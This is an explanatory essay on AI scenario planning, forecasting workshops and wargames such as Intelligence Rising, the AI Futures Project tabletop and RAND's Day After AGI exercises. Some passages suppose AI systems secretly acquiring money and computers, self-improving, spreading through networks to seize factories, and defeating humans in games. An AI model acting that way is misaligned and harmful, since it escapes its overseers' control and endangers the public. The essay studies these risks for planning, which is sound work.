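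Her colleague puts the chance at 70%. They disagree widely about timelines, but both estimates are above 20%, so they don't need to agree before hiring anyone. If she put the chance at 10%, the disagreement would affect the decision, and a workshop on timelines might be worth their time.

The threshold depends on how much of the loss the inspectors would avert. If they averted only a twentieth of it, hiring them would be worthwhile only above 40%. Debating timelines would not reduce the two officials' uncertainty about how effective the inspectors would be.

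The ministry may also be able to wait. At a 25% chance, hiring the inspectors now brings an average net gain of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. If a reliable warning would come early enough to hire them then, the ministry would pay only when it needed them, and the average gain would be 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1. So it should wait if it trusts that the warning will come in time. Conditional scenarios are useful for finding out which preparations can wait. Inspectors may take three years to train, while a ministry can draft an emergency order in a week.

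### What detail does to probability

A scenario needs enough detail for people to reason from it, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. For example, a scenario might have five steps: AI systems take over most programming, they then take over most AI research, the leading company keeps this secret, the government finds out late, and a foreign power steals the model. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so at least one step will probably not happen.

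The ministry's decision depends on how many steps must happen before the inspectors would be useful. If all five must happen, the chance is 33%, which is above the threshold, so hiring them would still be worthwhile. If eight such steps were needed, the chance would be 17%, and hiring them wouldn't be worthwhile. If the inspectors would be useful after only the first two steps, the chance would be 64%. So planners can use a detailed story to think with, but they should prefer preparations that depend on as few of its details as possible. This is hard because people tend to think a vivid story is more likely than it is.

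### How planners build a set of scenarios

Many governments and think tanks write several scenarios to avoid planning for only one future. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes scenario planning as judging a strategy by how well it does in each of several plausible futures.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other. They turned each into a yes/no question, such as whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the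 rest into about ten typical futures.

The team's judgement matters most when it discards scenarios. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority until progress sped up. Some readers would consider such a race quite likely. The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explained that these futures were less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. The number of final scenarios that involve misuse therefore does not indicate how likely misuse is.

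The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar method. For its first set, in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and identified five important uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office published the five scenarios only in April 2025, after AI had changed a great deal. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties (capability, access to models, security, adoption, the effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries) and again ends with five scenarios.

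| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few people use it widely, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many use it, job losses are considerable and many harms get through |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt, and international standards keep most systems secure |
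| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers race, neglect safety and build misaligned systems that pose severe risks |

The office wants civil servants in every department to start from these scenarios and ask what each would mean for their own area. An education official might test a plan to retrain office workers as programmers against all five. It could work in Slow Burn, but in Take-Off, AI would do the new jobs too. She could then change the plan, or decide in advance what evidence would make her abandon it. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what difference they make. The harms in them are therefore not predictions of what Britain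 will suffer. Canadian officials have tried something similar in person. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day in March 2025 when about 30 intelligence officials, researchers and industry representatives worked through possible AI futures in Ottawa.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios because, it argues, more data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. This is reasonable when one policy does well in all five, as training officials to test AI systems might. But departments have limited budgets, and they cannot decide what to fund without a rough idea of whether a scenario's chance is 5% or 50%. Without a number, some officials will treat all five scenarios as equally likely, and others will ignore the one they find strangest. The office could keep probabilities out of its scenarios and still publish a separate survey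 of how likely experts think each one is.

### Writing one's own path to superintelligence

Professionals write scenarios for others to use, but people can also learn from writing their own. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an event in 2024 at which each participant wrote a five-stage story about what would happen between then and *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. Participants then met in groups of three to read and revise each other's stories. For each stage, they asked themselves what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the story's events unfold up to that point. They asked similar questions about the chances that people would lose control of their future and that things would go well.

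Suppose Ana's median is 2036. In Ben's story, AI agents do most routine programming by the end of stage one, and Ana says seeing this would move her median to 2032. In stage two, a company uses the agents to double the speed of its research, and she moves to 2029. In stage three, other companies follow, and she stays at 2029 because she would already have expected that. Both of them learn from the exercise that Ana most needs to know whether agents will take over programming and speed up research. They can also use it to check her consistency. Since seeing stage one would move her median earlier, failing to see it should move her median later. If she can't think of anything that would move it later, her present date is probably too late.

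Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and most found the writing more valuable than the discussion. One organiser thought the workshop had mainly got people to do something they already wanted to do. This is a modest benefit, but busy people may not spend half a day writing unless they have arranged to do it with others.

Romeo Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student group. They dropped the questions about how each stage would change people's estimates and thought this improved the event. They also asked participants to forecast scores on seven AI tests for the end of January 2025, but later decided that three would have been enough. Forecasts of test scores are useful because everyone can see within a year who was right. But the dropped questions show participants which future events they disagree about,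 so a group that wants to understand its disagreements should probably keep them, perhaps for only one or two stages.

The choice of participants matters as much as the format. In 2022, UCLA EA, a student effective altruism group, held a weekend retreat at which nine undergraduates and three graduate students spent most of a day writing reports on AI timelines. They rated it 9.1 on average. Most of them forecast AGI within 15 years, and the organisers said that a recent DeepMind paper had heavily influenced them. The organisers also regretted that nobody had argued well for longer timelines. A commenter objected that AI safety enthusiasts were a biased sample, and that people who had built AI systems for real use would have known about unpublished failures. Rapid progress since then has made the students' forecasts look more reasonable, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection to the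 method.

### Forecasts that depend on a warning or a law

A group that has agreed on some scenarios can ask how likely certain events in them are, and how much one event would tell it about another. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this in AI Pathways, a two-day workshop for about 20 people, some of them experts on AI or policy and others professional forecasters. (The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes a different project with the same name.)

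The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, society had decided to stop at models only a little better than GPT-4, and in another, an international organisation owned the only superintelligence. In the third, people handed more and more decisions to AI until the human population began to fall. In the last, a company secretly let an AI improve itself, and everyone was dead by 2030. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each future, and the organisers turned the most important into questions for mixed teams to forecast.

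Participants gave the United States a 10% chance of limiting the computing power used in training by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. Many thought such a *warning shot* would let governments pass laws that had been politically impossible. The word "catastrophe" is misleading, because a disaster qualified if it led one senior leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This low threshold helps explain why participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030. They gave only a 2% chance to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then.

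Other questions concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model carry out tasks by repeatedly calling itself. Participants gave a 90% chance that such programs would improve the software around the model without human help. The chance fell to 67% if the government restricted models' access to their own programming interfaces, and to 60% if it also banned the release of the most powerful models. Participants gave the first restriction only a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027. Metaculus concluded that anyone worried about self-improving programs could do a lot of good by making that restriction more likely.

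This conclusion doesn't follow from the forecasts alone. A government that restricts AI probably has voters and companies that are already worried, and self-improvement might be less likely there even without the law. The drop from 90% to 67% therefore includes the effects of both the law and whatever led to it. Asking people to imagine that the government had decided by tossing a coin would come closer to isolating the law's effect. The same caution applies to warning shots, although in that case it is easier to see how a disaster could cause the new law.

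Metaculus asked readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or information could easily change them. Only five or six people answered the typical question, so one person changing their mind could move the median. Participants gave a 15% chance that reporting large training runs would be required by 2026. President Biden introduced such a requirement in October 2023, about six months after the workshop, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. This doesn't show that 15% was wrong, since unlikely events do happen, but the requirement came without anything most people would call an AI catastrophe. That suggests the participants may have overestimated how much new laws depend on warning shots.

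### Economists reason from three levels of AI

Economists often dismiss questions about AGI because they don't expect it soon. Convergence Analysis' *Threshold 2030* reports on a conference in Boston in October 2024 that avoided this problem by telling 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters what AI would be able to do, and asking them to set aside their own expectations about its progress. In the first of three scenarios, AI in 2030 was a better version of 2024's chatbots. In the second, it did 95% of well-defined tasks better than people but still needed supervision. In the third, it was better than people at all mental work.

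On the first day, each participant wrote alone about how each scenario would affect jobs, prices, inequality and government. On the second day, five groups drew diagrams linking measurable quantities, such as the length of clinical trials, to outcomes such as productivity. They then predicted some of these quantities for 2030, assuming the third scenario. Some participants described 40% unemployment in that scenario, with the state paying everyone an income.

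The participants also forecast what they actually expected to happen, and these forecasts were far less dramatic. By 2030 they expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a 2% rise in global unemployment. When they debated whether workers' share of national income would fall, most came to think it would stay about the same.

Participants could describe an economic collapse in the third scenario and still forecast a small change in unemployment without contradicting themselves. A participant who gave that scenario a 5% chance, expected it to raise unemployment by 35 percentage points, and expected no change otherwise would forecast an average rise of 1.75 points. Another might think the scenario quite likely but expect firms to take years to adopt the technology. Convergence Analysis reports that participants expected slow adoption, but its summary gives no probabilities for the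 three scenarios, so readers can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public picked one of three scenarios for AI in 2030, the lowest being slow progress, and forecast its effects on the American economy over 5 and 25 years (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). All four groups expected substantial advances by 2030. Asking both questions makes it easier to tell whether two people disagree about AI or about economics, and a conference could do the same by adding one question that takes ten minutes.

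Threshold 2030 was probably more useful for finding gaps in knowledge than for predicting anything. Participants wrote more than 80 questions for forecasters to answer, and the report found very few concrete policy ideas for dealing with AI's economic effects. The organisers also hoped to bring economists and AI policy experts closer together, but any agreement participants reached while assuming a scenario was about its consequences, not its likelihood.

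### Finding the question that would change a forecast

Scenarios are more useful if people can tell early which one is coming true. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal that planners write groups of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is emerging. Choosing the questions is difficult because an event can be dramatic, or popular with forecasters, without providing much evidence about the long term.

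*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding better forecasting questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. She then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise this estimate a lot. The expert chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, each time building on the previous event. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of events with the probability of the final outcome after each.

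One question can be better than another. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might consider two possible events. Event A is an AI system killing a million people by 2030. Event B is a developer having to shut down an AI that had secretly acquired money and computers.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 1% | 40% |
| Estimate of extinction if it happens | 60% | 16% |
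| Estimate of extinction if it doesn't | 9.5% | 6% |
| Average change in the estimate | 1 point | 4.8 points |

Event A would be far more shocking, but it almost certainly won't happen, and this person would learn very little from its absence. She would learn more from event B, whether or not it happened. In both columns, the probability-weighted average of her two later estimates is 10%, as it must be if she is consistent.

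McCaslin and colleagues use a measure from information theory that gives more credit to large changes. The uncertainty in an estimate *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a question is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after learning the answer. Dividing this by the present uncertainty gives the share that the question is expected to remove. Event B would remove 4.0% of this person's uncertainty and event A 2.4%, so B still wins, but by less.

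The team turned the experts' suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their minds about extinction. One of the best questions was whether by 2030 AI systems would exclude many people in some country from ordinary life, for instance by freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for more than a year. For comparison, the superforecasters did the same with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

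This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Only eight people judged the questions, sometimes spending less than a minute on an answer. The comparison covered 13 of the 75 questions, after the team had filtered them, while the website questions only had to be popular. This may have favoured the interviews. Most importantly, the superforecasters were predicting how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those predictions until it is clear whether the events have happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onwards.

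Even the best question would have removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Two people can also learn from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. If a sceptic goes from 1% to 2% and a worried colleague from 20% to 40%, the gap between them doubles. McCaslin and colleagues therefore measure separately how much a question is expected to reduce disagreement.

Organisers with less time could still use the interview. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts understood the method in about ten minutes but tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, so an interviewer should keep asking for more likely ones. The researchers also regretted not asking the experts how likely their chosen events were, because nobody can work out a question's value without those probabilities.

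### Working back from a wanted future

In most of the exercises described so far, participants start from an assumption and work out what follows. Backcasting suits people who know what they want but not how to get there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024, which RAND organised with the Long Run Institute. The 12 participants included business leaders, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

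The organisers gave participants two pleasant futures set in 2045. In one, AI supported local production and direct democracy, and in the other, people with and without AI enhancements lived in harmony. Participants had to imagine living in these futures and explain how they had come about: what people had done between 2025 and 2030, what had happened next, and which surprises had helped or got in the way. They also discussed three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The organisers hoped that these cases would make participants' stories more realistic while reminding them how much can change.

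The resulting policies were fairly general, such as rules that balanced innovation against the public good, a more flexible regulator and more international cooperation. Few people would object to any of these, and participants could probably have reached them without imagining 2045. The method makes it easy to be vague, since participants know that the story ends well and don't have to show that their policy was the reason. Lempert and colleagues thought that history had helped, but they had no workshop without it for comparison, and they recommend designing the next one to test this. They would also let participants write the futures themselves, which seems wise, because people may work harder to reach a future they want.

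### Testing a policy by writing out what happens

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, wants policy proposals to be much more specific. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose policies to write a plausible story in which their policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals would fail this test because their authors have never had to say what happens next.

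Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find she doesn't know which countries would take part or who would own the computers. Someone who recommends retraining because it helped workers displaced by earlier machines has to explain which jobs workers would move to if AI could do the new ones too. Similarly, those who want America to beat China to AGI have to explain what America would do with a one-year lead before China caught up, a question the project quotes from the writer Gwern.

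The test also exposes plans in which people ignore their own interests. It checks, at each stage of the story, whether every actor has already taken the steps that would serve it best. A country that signs a treaty to slow down may still gain by cheating, so the author has to explain why it wouldn't or how the others would notice. A reader replied that governments don't always act rationally, and that a personal insult to a president could change American policy more than any calculation of national interest. The project accepts that actors sometimes fail to pursue their interests, but authors should explain why.

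Writing the scenario exposed a problem in one of the project's own plans, which was for the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became better than the best programmers. When the writers reached that point in the story, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and this changed what they recommend doing now. In a list of principles, they could have called for a "verified pause" without noticing the problem.

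According to the project, a policy that passes the test may still be a bad one. The project also acknowledges that a written scenario doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, takes busy officials longer to read than a list of principles, and can make its authors too confident in a single future. It therefore recommends writing several scenarios and looking for policies that work in most of them. The test is also less suited to small measures. It would be unfair to reject a law making AI companies liable for harm just because it did nothing to stop two superpowers racing, since it might still prevent some accidents.

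In July 2026 the AI Futures Project tried the method at full length in *AI 2040*, which describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of *AI 2040*, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The writers assume that China cheats as much as it can. They estimate that it could hide about 1.5% of the chips and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The two governments therefore have a deadline for making AI safe. Scenario scrutiny should produce results of this kind, though this one is only as reliable as the estimate of the hidden chips.

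However, the authors also decide what America does. Astral Codex Ten says openly that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while America's rivals have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a story can't test a policy if its authors assume the political change the policy depends on. He points out that individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years.

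The low chance of adoption is a weak objection, because a plan for the American government has to describe what would happen if the government carried it out, and publishing the plan may make adoption more likely. The main difficulty is that the government would have to keep making good choices for 14 years. If each of three successive administrations had an 80% chance of keeping to the agreement, it would survive all three only about half the time, which is close to the authors' estimate for ten years. A fair test would therefore include a scenario in which America follows the plan until 2033 and then abandons it. The plan would be worth starting even with unreliable politicians if this left the world safer than doing nothing, but it might not be if the two countries then resumed the race with much better AI.

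Critics can raise such questions because the authors wrote the whole plan down. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says the plan relies too much on good conduct, but praises it for being specific, since most proposals are too abstract for anyone to find their faults on paper. The authors ask critics to compare Plan A with realistic alternatives, which is fair, because a plan to react to events as they come also depends on politicians making good choices, even though it doesn't list them.

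Outside reviewers can point out where a scenario is too convenient, but its authors still decide how to respond. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises in which different people play the American government, the Chinese government and the companies. It values these exercises partly because each player pursues their own role's interests. A player who wants China to sign an agreement has to persuade the person playing China, rather than simply writing that it signs.

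## Role-played exercises on AI races and AI crises

In three well-known exercises, participants play governments and companies dealing with much more capable AI. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams race towards transformative AI over many fictional years. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts late in such a race, when AI is about to speed up its own development. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises put participants in a meeting of senior American officials during a crisis.

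| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The present, with transformative AI still years away | April 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder | A crisis 12 to 18 months ahead |
| Roles | The American and Chinese governments and two AI companies | Governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves | Usually members of the US National Security Council |
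| Players and length | Usually 8 to 12 people, about four and a half hours | 8 to 14 people, four hours | 10 to 16 people, two hours |
| How outcomes are decided | The facilitator's judgement, numerical scores and dice | The players' moves, including those of whoever plays the AI systems | The organisers write both turns beforehand |
| What organisers record | The main events, for some games | Mostly impressions, their own and the players' | The issues discussed, and the capabilities and plans participants wanted |

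The organisers call all three tabletop exercises. In RAND's, however, participants' decisions don't change what happens next, whereas in the other two they do.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of the open game that Avin and colleagues described, in which almost everything depended on the facilitator. In 2019 the designers added rules, scores and a fixed list of technologies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three of the designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

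Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for military power, diplomatic influence ("soft power"), cyber power and money. It also has a single resource for AI research, which represents its researchers, data and computers.

A turn represents two years. Each team may take two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or blockading a port, and divides its research capacity among projects. With only two actions, a government may have to choose between trying to win the next election and regulating AI. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once.

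For example, China's team might publicly offer to share safety research while secretly trying to steal Alphabet's work. The facilitator weighs the two teams' cyber power, rolls a die and tells only China's players whether they succeeded. Alphabet's players may not discover until the last turn that they have lost their lead.

Research advances through four levels. The designers call the top level *radically transformative AI* and compare its effects to those of farming or the steam engine, which is close to the field's usual definition of transformative AI. Along the way, new products cause problems such as disinformation or unemployment, and a score for global stability tends to fall unless a player uses an action to address them.

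When a team deploys a top-level system, it rolls a die to determine whether the system is safe, with better odds if the team has done more safety research. Several teams often reach this level on the same turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each of three teams has an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51%, so under these rules one joint project is much safer than three equally careful rivals.

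In one early online game, as its players later described it, the American team spent about six fictional years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI, and all four teams eventually signed. China's player had decided at the start to appear cooperative while building up cyber power, because he expected his opponents to be kind people. He posted an amended draft without a promise not to hack, and the American player signed it without noticing. When China came close to winning through cyber power, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore some forbidden research. Alphabet went further and openly began work on AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

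Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but hadn't understood the rules for secret moves, so a beginner's mistake helped cause the exercise's nuclear war. Real leaders also misunderstand their options, but someone who read only that an agreement had collapsed and a war had followed would probably blame both on incentives.

Across the 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw companies race almost every time research was public. The companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it. Governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one important team usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its system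 a chance to wait for safety reasons, but no team took it.

The good endings nearly always involved coordination. In some games, players paused before anyone reached the top level of AI, which often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators suspected this was less realistic. They also came to think the American and Chinese governments would have to guarantee each other's independence before either reached that level. Without a guarantee, the government that is behind may expect to lose everything and decide to attack while it still can. The facilitators acknowledge that nobody knows how to make this promise believable, since the winner could break it.

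All these conclusions rest on the memories and notes of the three facilitators, who filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. They later reread their forms, listed what they had learned and sorted the answers together. They had also designed the game, judged the players' moves and exchanged experiences along the way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. They acknowledge most of this.

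The games' findings about particular countries may mostly reflect who was playing. People playing China tended to be more consistent than those playing America and at least as careful about safety, and agreements often broke down after a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. But most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, and no in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

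### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts in April 2027 of *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. An American company has just built a *superhuman coder*, an AI that programs better, faster and more cheaply than the best human programmers. China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. AI is significantly accelerating research on both sides.

The project chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". It considers major government intervention unlikely before someone automates research engineering, and it doubts that any company will be secure enough by then to keep China out. It expects governments to consider extreme measures after April 2027. The late start saves players two hours of play before the difficult decisions. But it also prevents them from trying anything a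 government could have done earlier, including steps to prevent the theft and the race they start with.

More than 30 early runs of the exercise ended in very different ways, though most reached superintelligence. In some, governments did little and left power with the leading company. The AI did what people intended in some runs but not in others. Every run included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated into a third world war.

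AI 2027 drew on more than a dozen such exercises, involving hundreds of people, and then became the starting point for further ones. If one of these later games unfolds much as the scenario does, the resemblance is therefore not independent evidence for the scenario.

One player has described two variants that differ mainly in which government takes the danger seriously. In the first, the American government was more worried and more competent than the designers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and people stayed in control without much trouble. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AI systems won easily. The person playing the AI systems draws the systems' goals from a range that includes harmful and harmless ones.

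The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could keep racing and probably win, accepting some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore gained from almost any deal America proposed. When China proposed the deal, it had fewer computers and nothing America wanted, and even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder, though it had little time because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. Each variant was played only once, and another player in the American role might have given way.

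The second game also produced a surprise of the kind that Schelling valued. Taiwan became more important after missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining computing power. The destruction had seemed likely to make chips matter less for a while. The player realised that a new type of AI that needed new chips could also make Taiwan more important, without any attack.

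### RAND's method and the Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND used its *Day After* method in studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in the 1990s, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AGI version needs no preparation and takes two hours, so RAND can run it many times with different people. RAND's Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, which comes to 13 or 14 people per run.

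Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and participants ask questions, discuss the options that their fictional staff have prepared and agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and participants advise the president again. At the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first answers. Some groups also work out what could have prevented the crisis.

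A notetaker records the issues that people's advice depended on, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans, or *playbooks*, they wanted ready. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a scenario that was run four times, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, participants learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

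Participants' advice changed completely with the suspected attacker.

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and forestalling Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | The opponent |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| An uncontrolled AI | Locking down networks to stop the AI spreading | A partner whose help is urgent |

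In every run, participants tried to work out who was responsible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help to protect the world's networks. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

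A simplified example shows when the president should take only these steps and wait for evidence. Suppose confronting China is worth 10 if China is responsible and −20 if an AI is, because confrontation would turn a necessary partner into an enemy. Cooperating with China is worth 10 if an AI is responsible and −5 if China is. Protecting networks and waiting is worth 4 in both cases. If *q* is the probability that China is responsible, confrontation has an expected value of 30*q* − 20, which is more than 4 only when *q* is above 80%. Cooperation has an expected value of 10 − 15*q*, which is more than 4 only when *q* is below 40%. Between 40% and 80%, the president should wait. If *q* is 60%, evidence that raises it to 90% would therefore change the decision, but evidence that raises it to 65% would not.

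In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown. In all four runs, participants said that America would need other countries' help, including China's, and wished that the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way for the government to analyse an AI quickly. Many pointed out that AI companies employ most of the people who could do this analysis.

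Two groups discussed what the public should do, and participants in both disagreed. Some wanted citizens to help, perhaps by destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, but 11 of those were in the last run. In the other three, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 39 places. These three runs are therefore better evidence of what policy analysts would advise than of what a cabinet would do. Participants also got a clear answer about the attacker within a week of scenario time. Real officials might wait much longer for an answer, and some might not believe it.

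RAND may run the scenario again with some of the capabilities participants requested already in place. This would be a valuable test, because people who ask for a tool during a crisis don't necessarily know whether it would help.

### From a race to AGI to unrest at home

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which the crisis is a race to AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that its system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

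Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them itself. They also disagreed about the main danger. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

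Much of this disagreement came from differing views on whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures, and took more seriously options that might destabilise relations with China. Participants' views of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. RAND could separate these disputes by giving some groups a precise definition and letting others use their own.

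In autumn 2026 RAND published a synthesis of 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. The synthesis concerns a possible period in which people might lose technical control of AI while the economy and public trust in institutions were also failing. RAND uses the players' advice to identify what institutions should prepare beforehand, which decisions would matter most once the crisis began, and what plans they would need to get through it. The five scenarios range from a surprise cyberattack to energy on the Korean peninsula. A recommendation that players make in all five is less likely to depend on the details of any one scenario.

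RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026. The two sets probably overlap, since both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so adding the totals would probably count some games twice. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could support them.

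They also expected governments to run short of money just when more people needed help. For example, a country might have 100 workers, each of whom pays 10 in income tax when employed and receives 15 when unemployed. With five out of work, the government collects 950 and pays out 75. With 25 out of work, it collects 750 and pays out 375, so the amount left for everything else falls from 875 to 375. The country may be producing more than before, but the government taxes wages, and the gains have gone to the owners of the AI.

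Players repeatedly raised the possibility that a few AI companies would become as powerful as governments. They also found no easy answer to how quickly to adopt AI, since moving fast to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while moving slowly could mean losing ground abroad. RAND recommends tracking the labour market in real time and having legislators approve emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. It also recommends that governments test shorter working weeks and universal basic income before a crisis.

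The scenarios assumed severe disruption, so these warnings aren't a forecast of mass unemployment. The economists at Threshold 2030 also described a collapse when the organisers told them to assume very capable AI, yet expected only a small rise in unemployment. RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, and staff then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. The synthesis still calls for some caution, because any summary of 26 discussions, by a person or an AI, can easily lose an opinion that only one or two players held, and such an opinion may be the most useful thing a game produces.

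In the seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China encourages unrest by exploiting Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. They thought that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without good communication with federal agencies, and that the United States and its allies lacked an adequate way to jointly identify the attacker.

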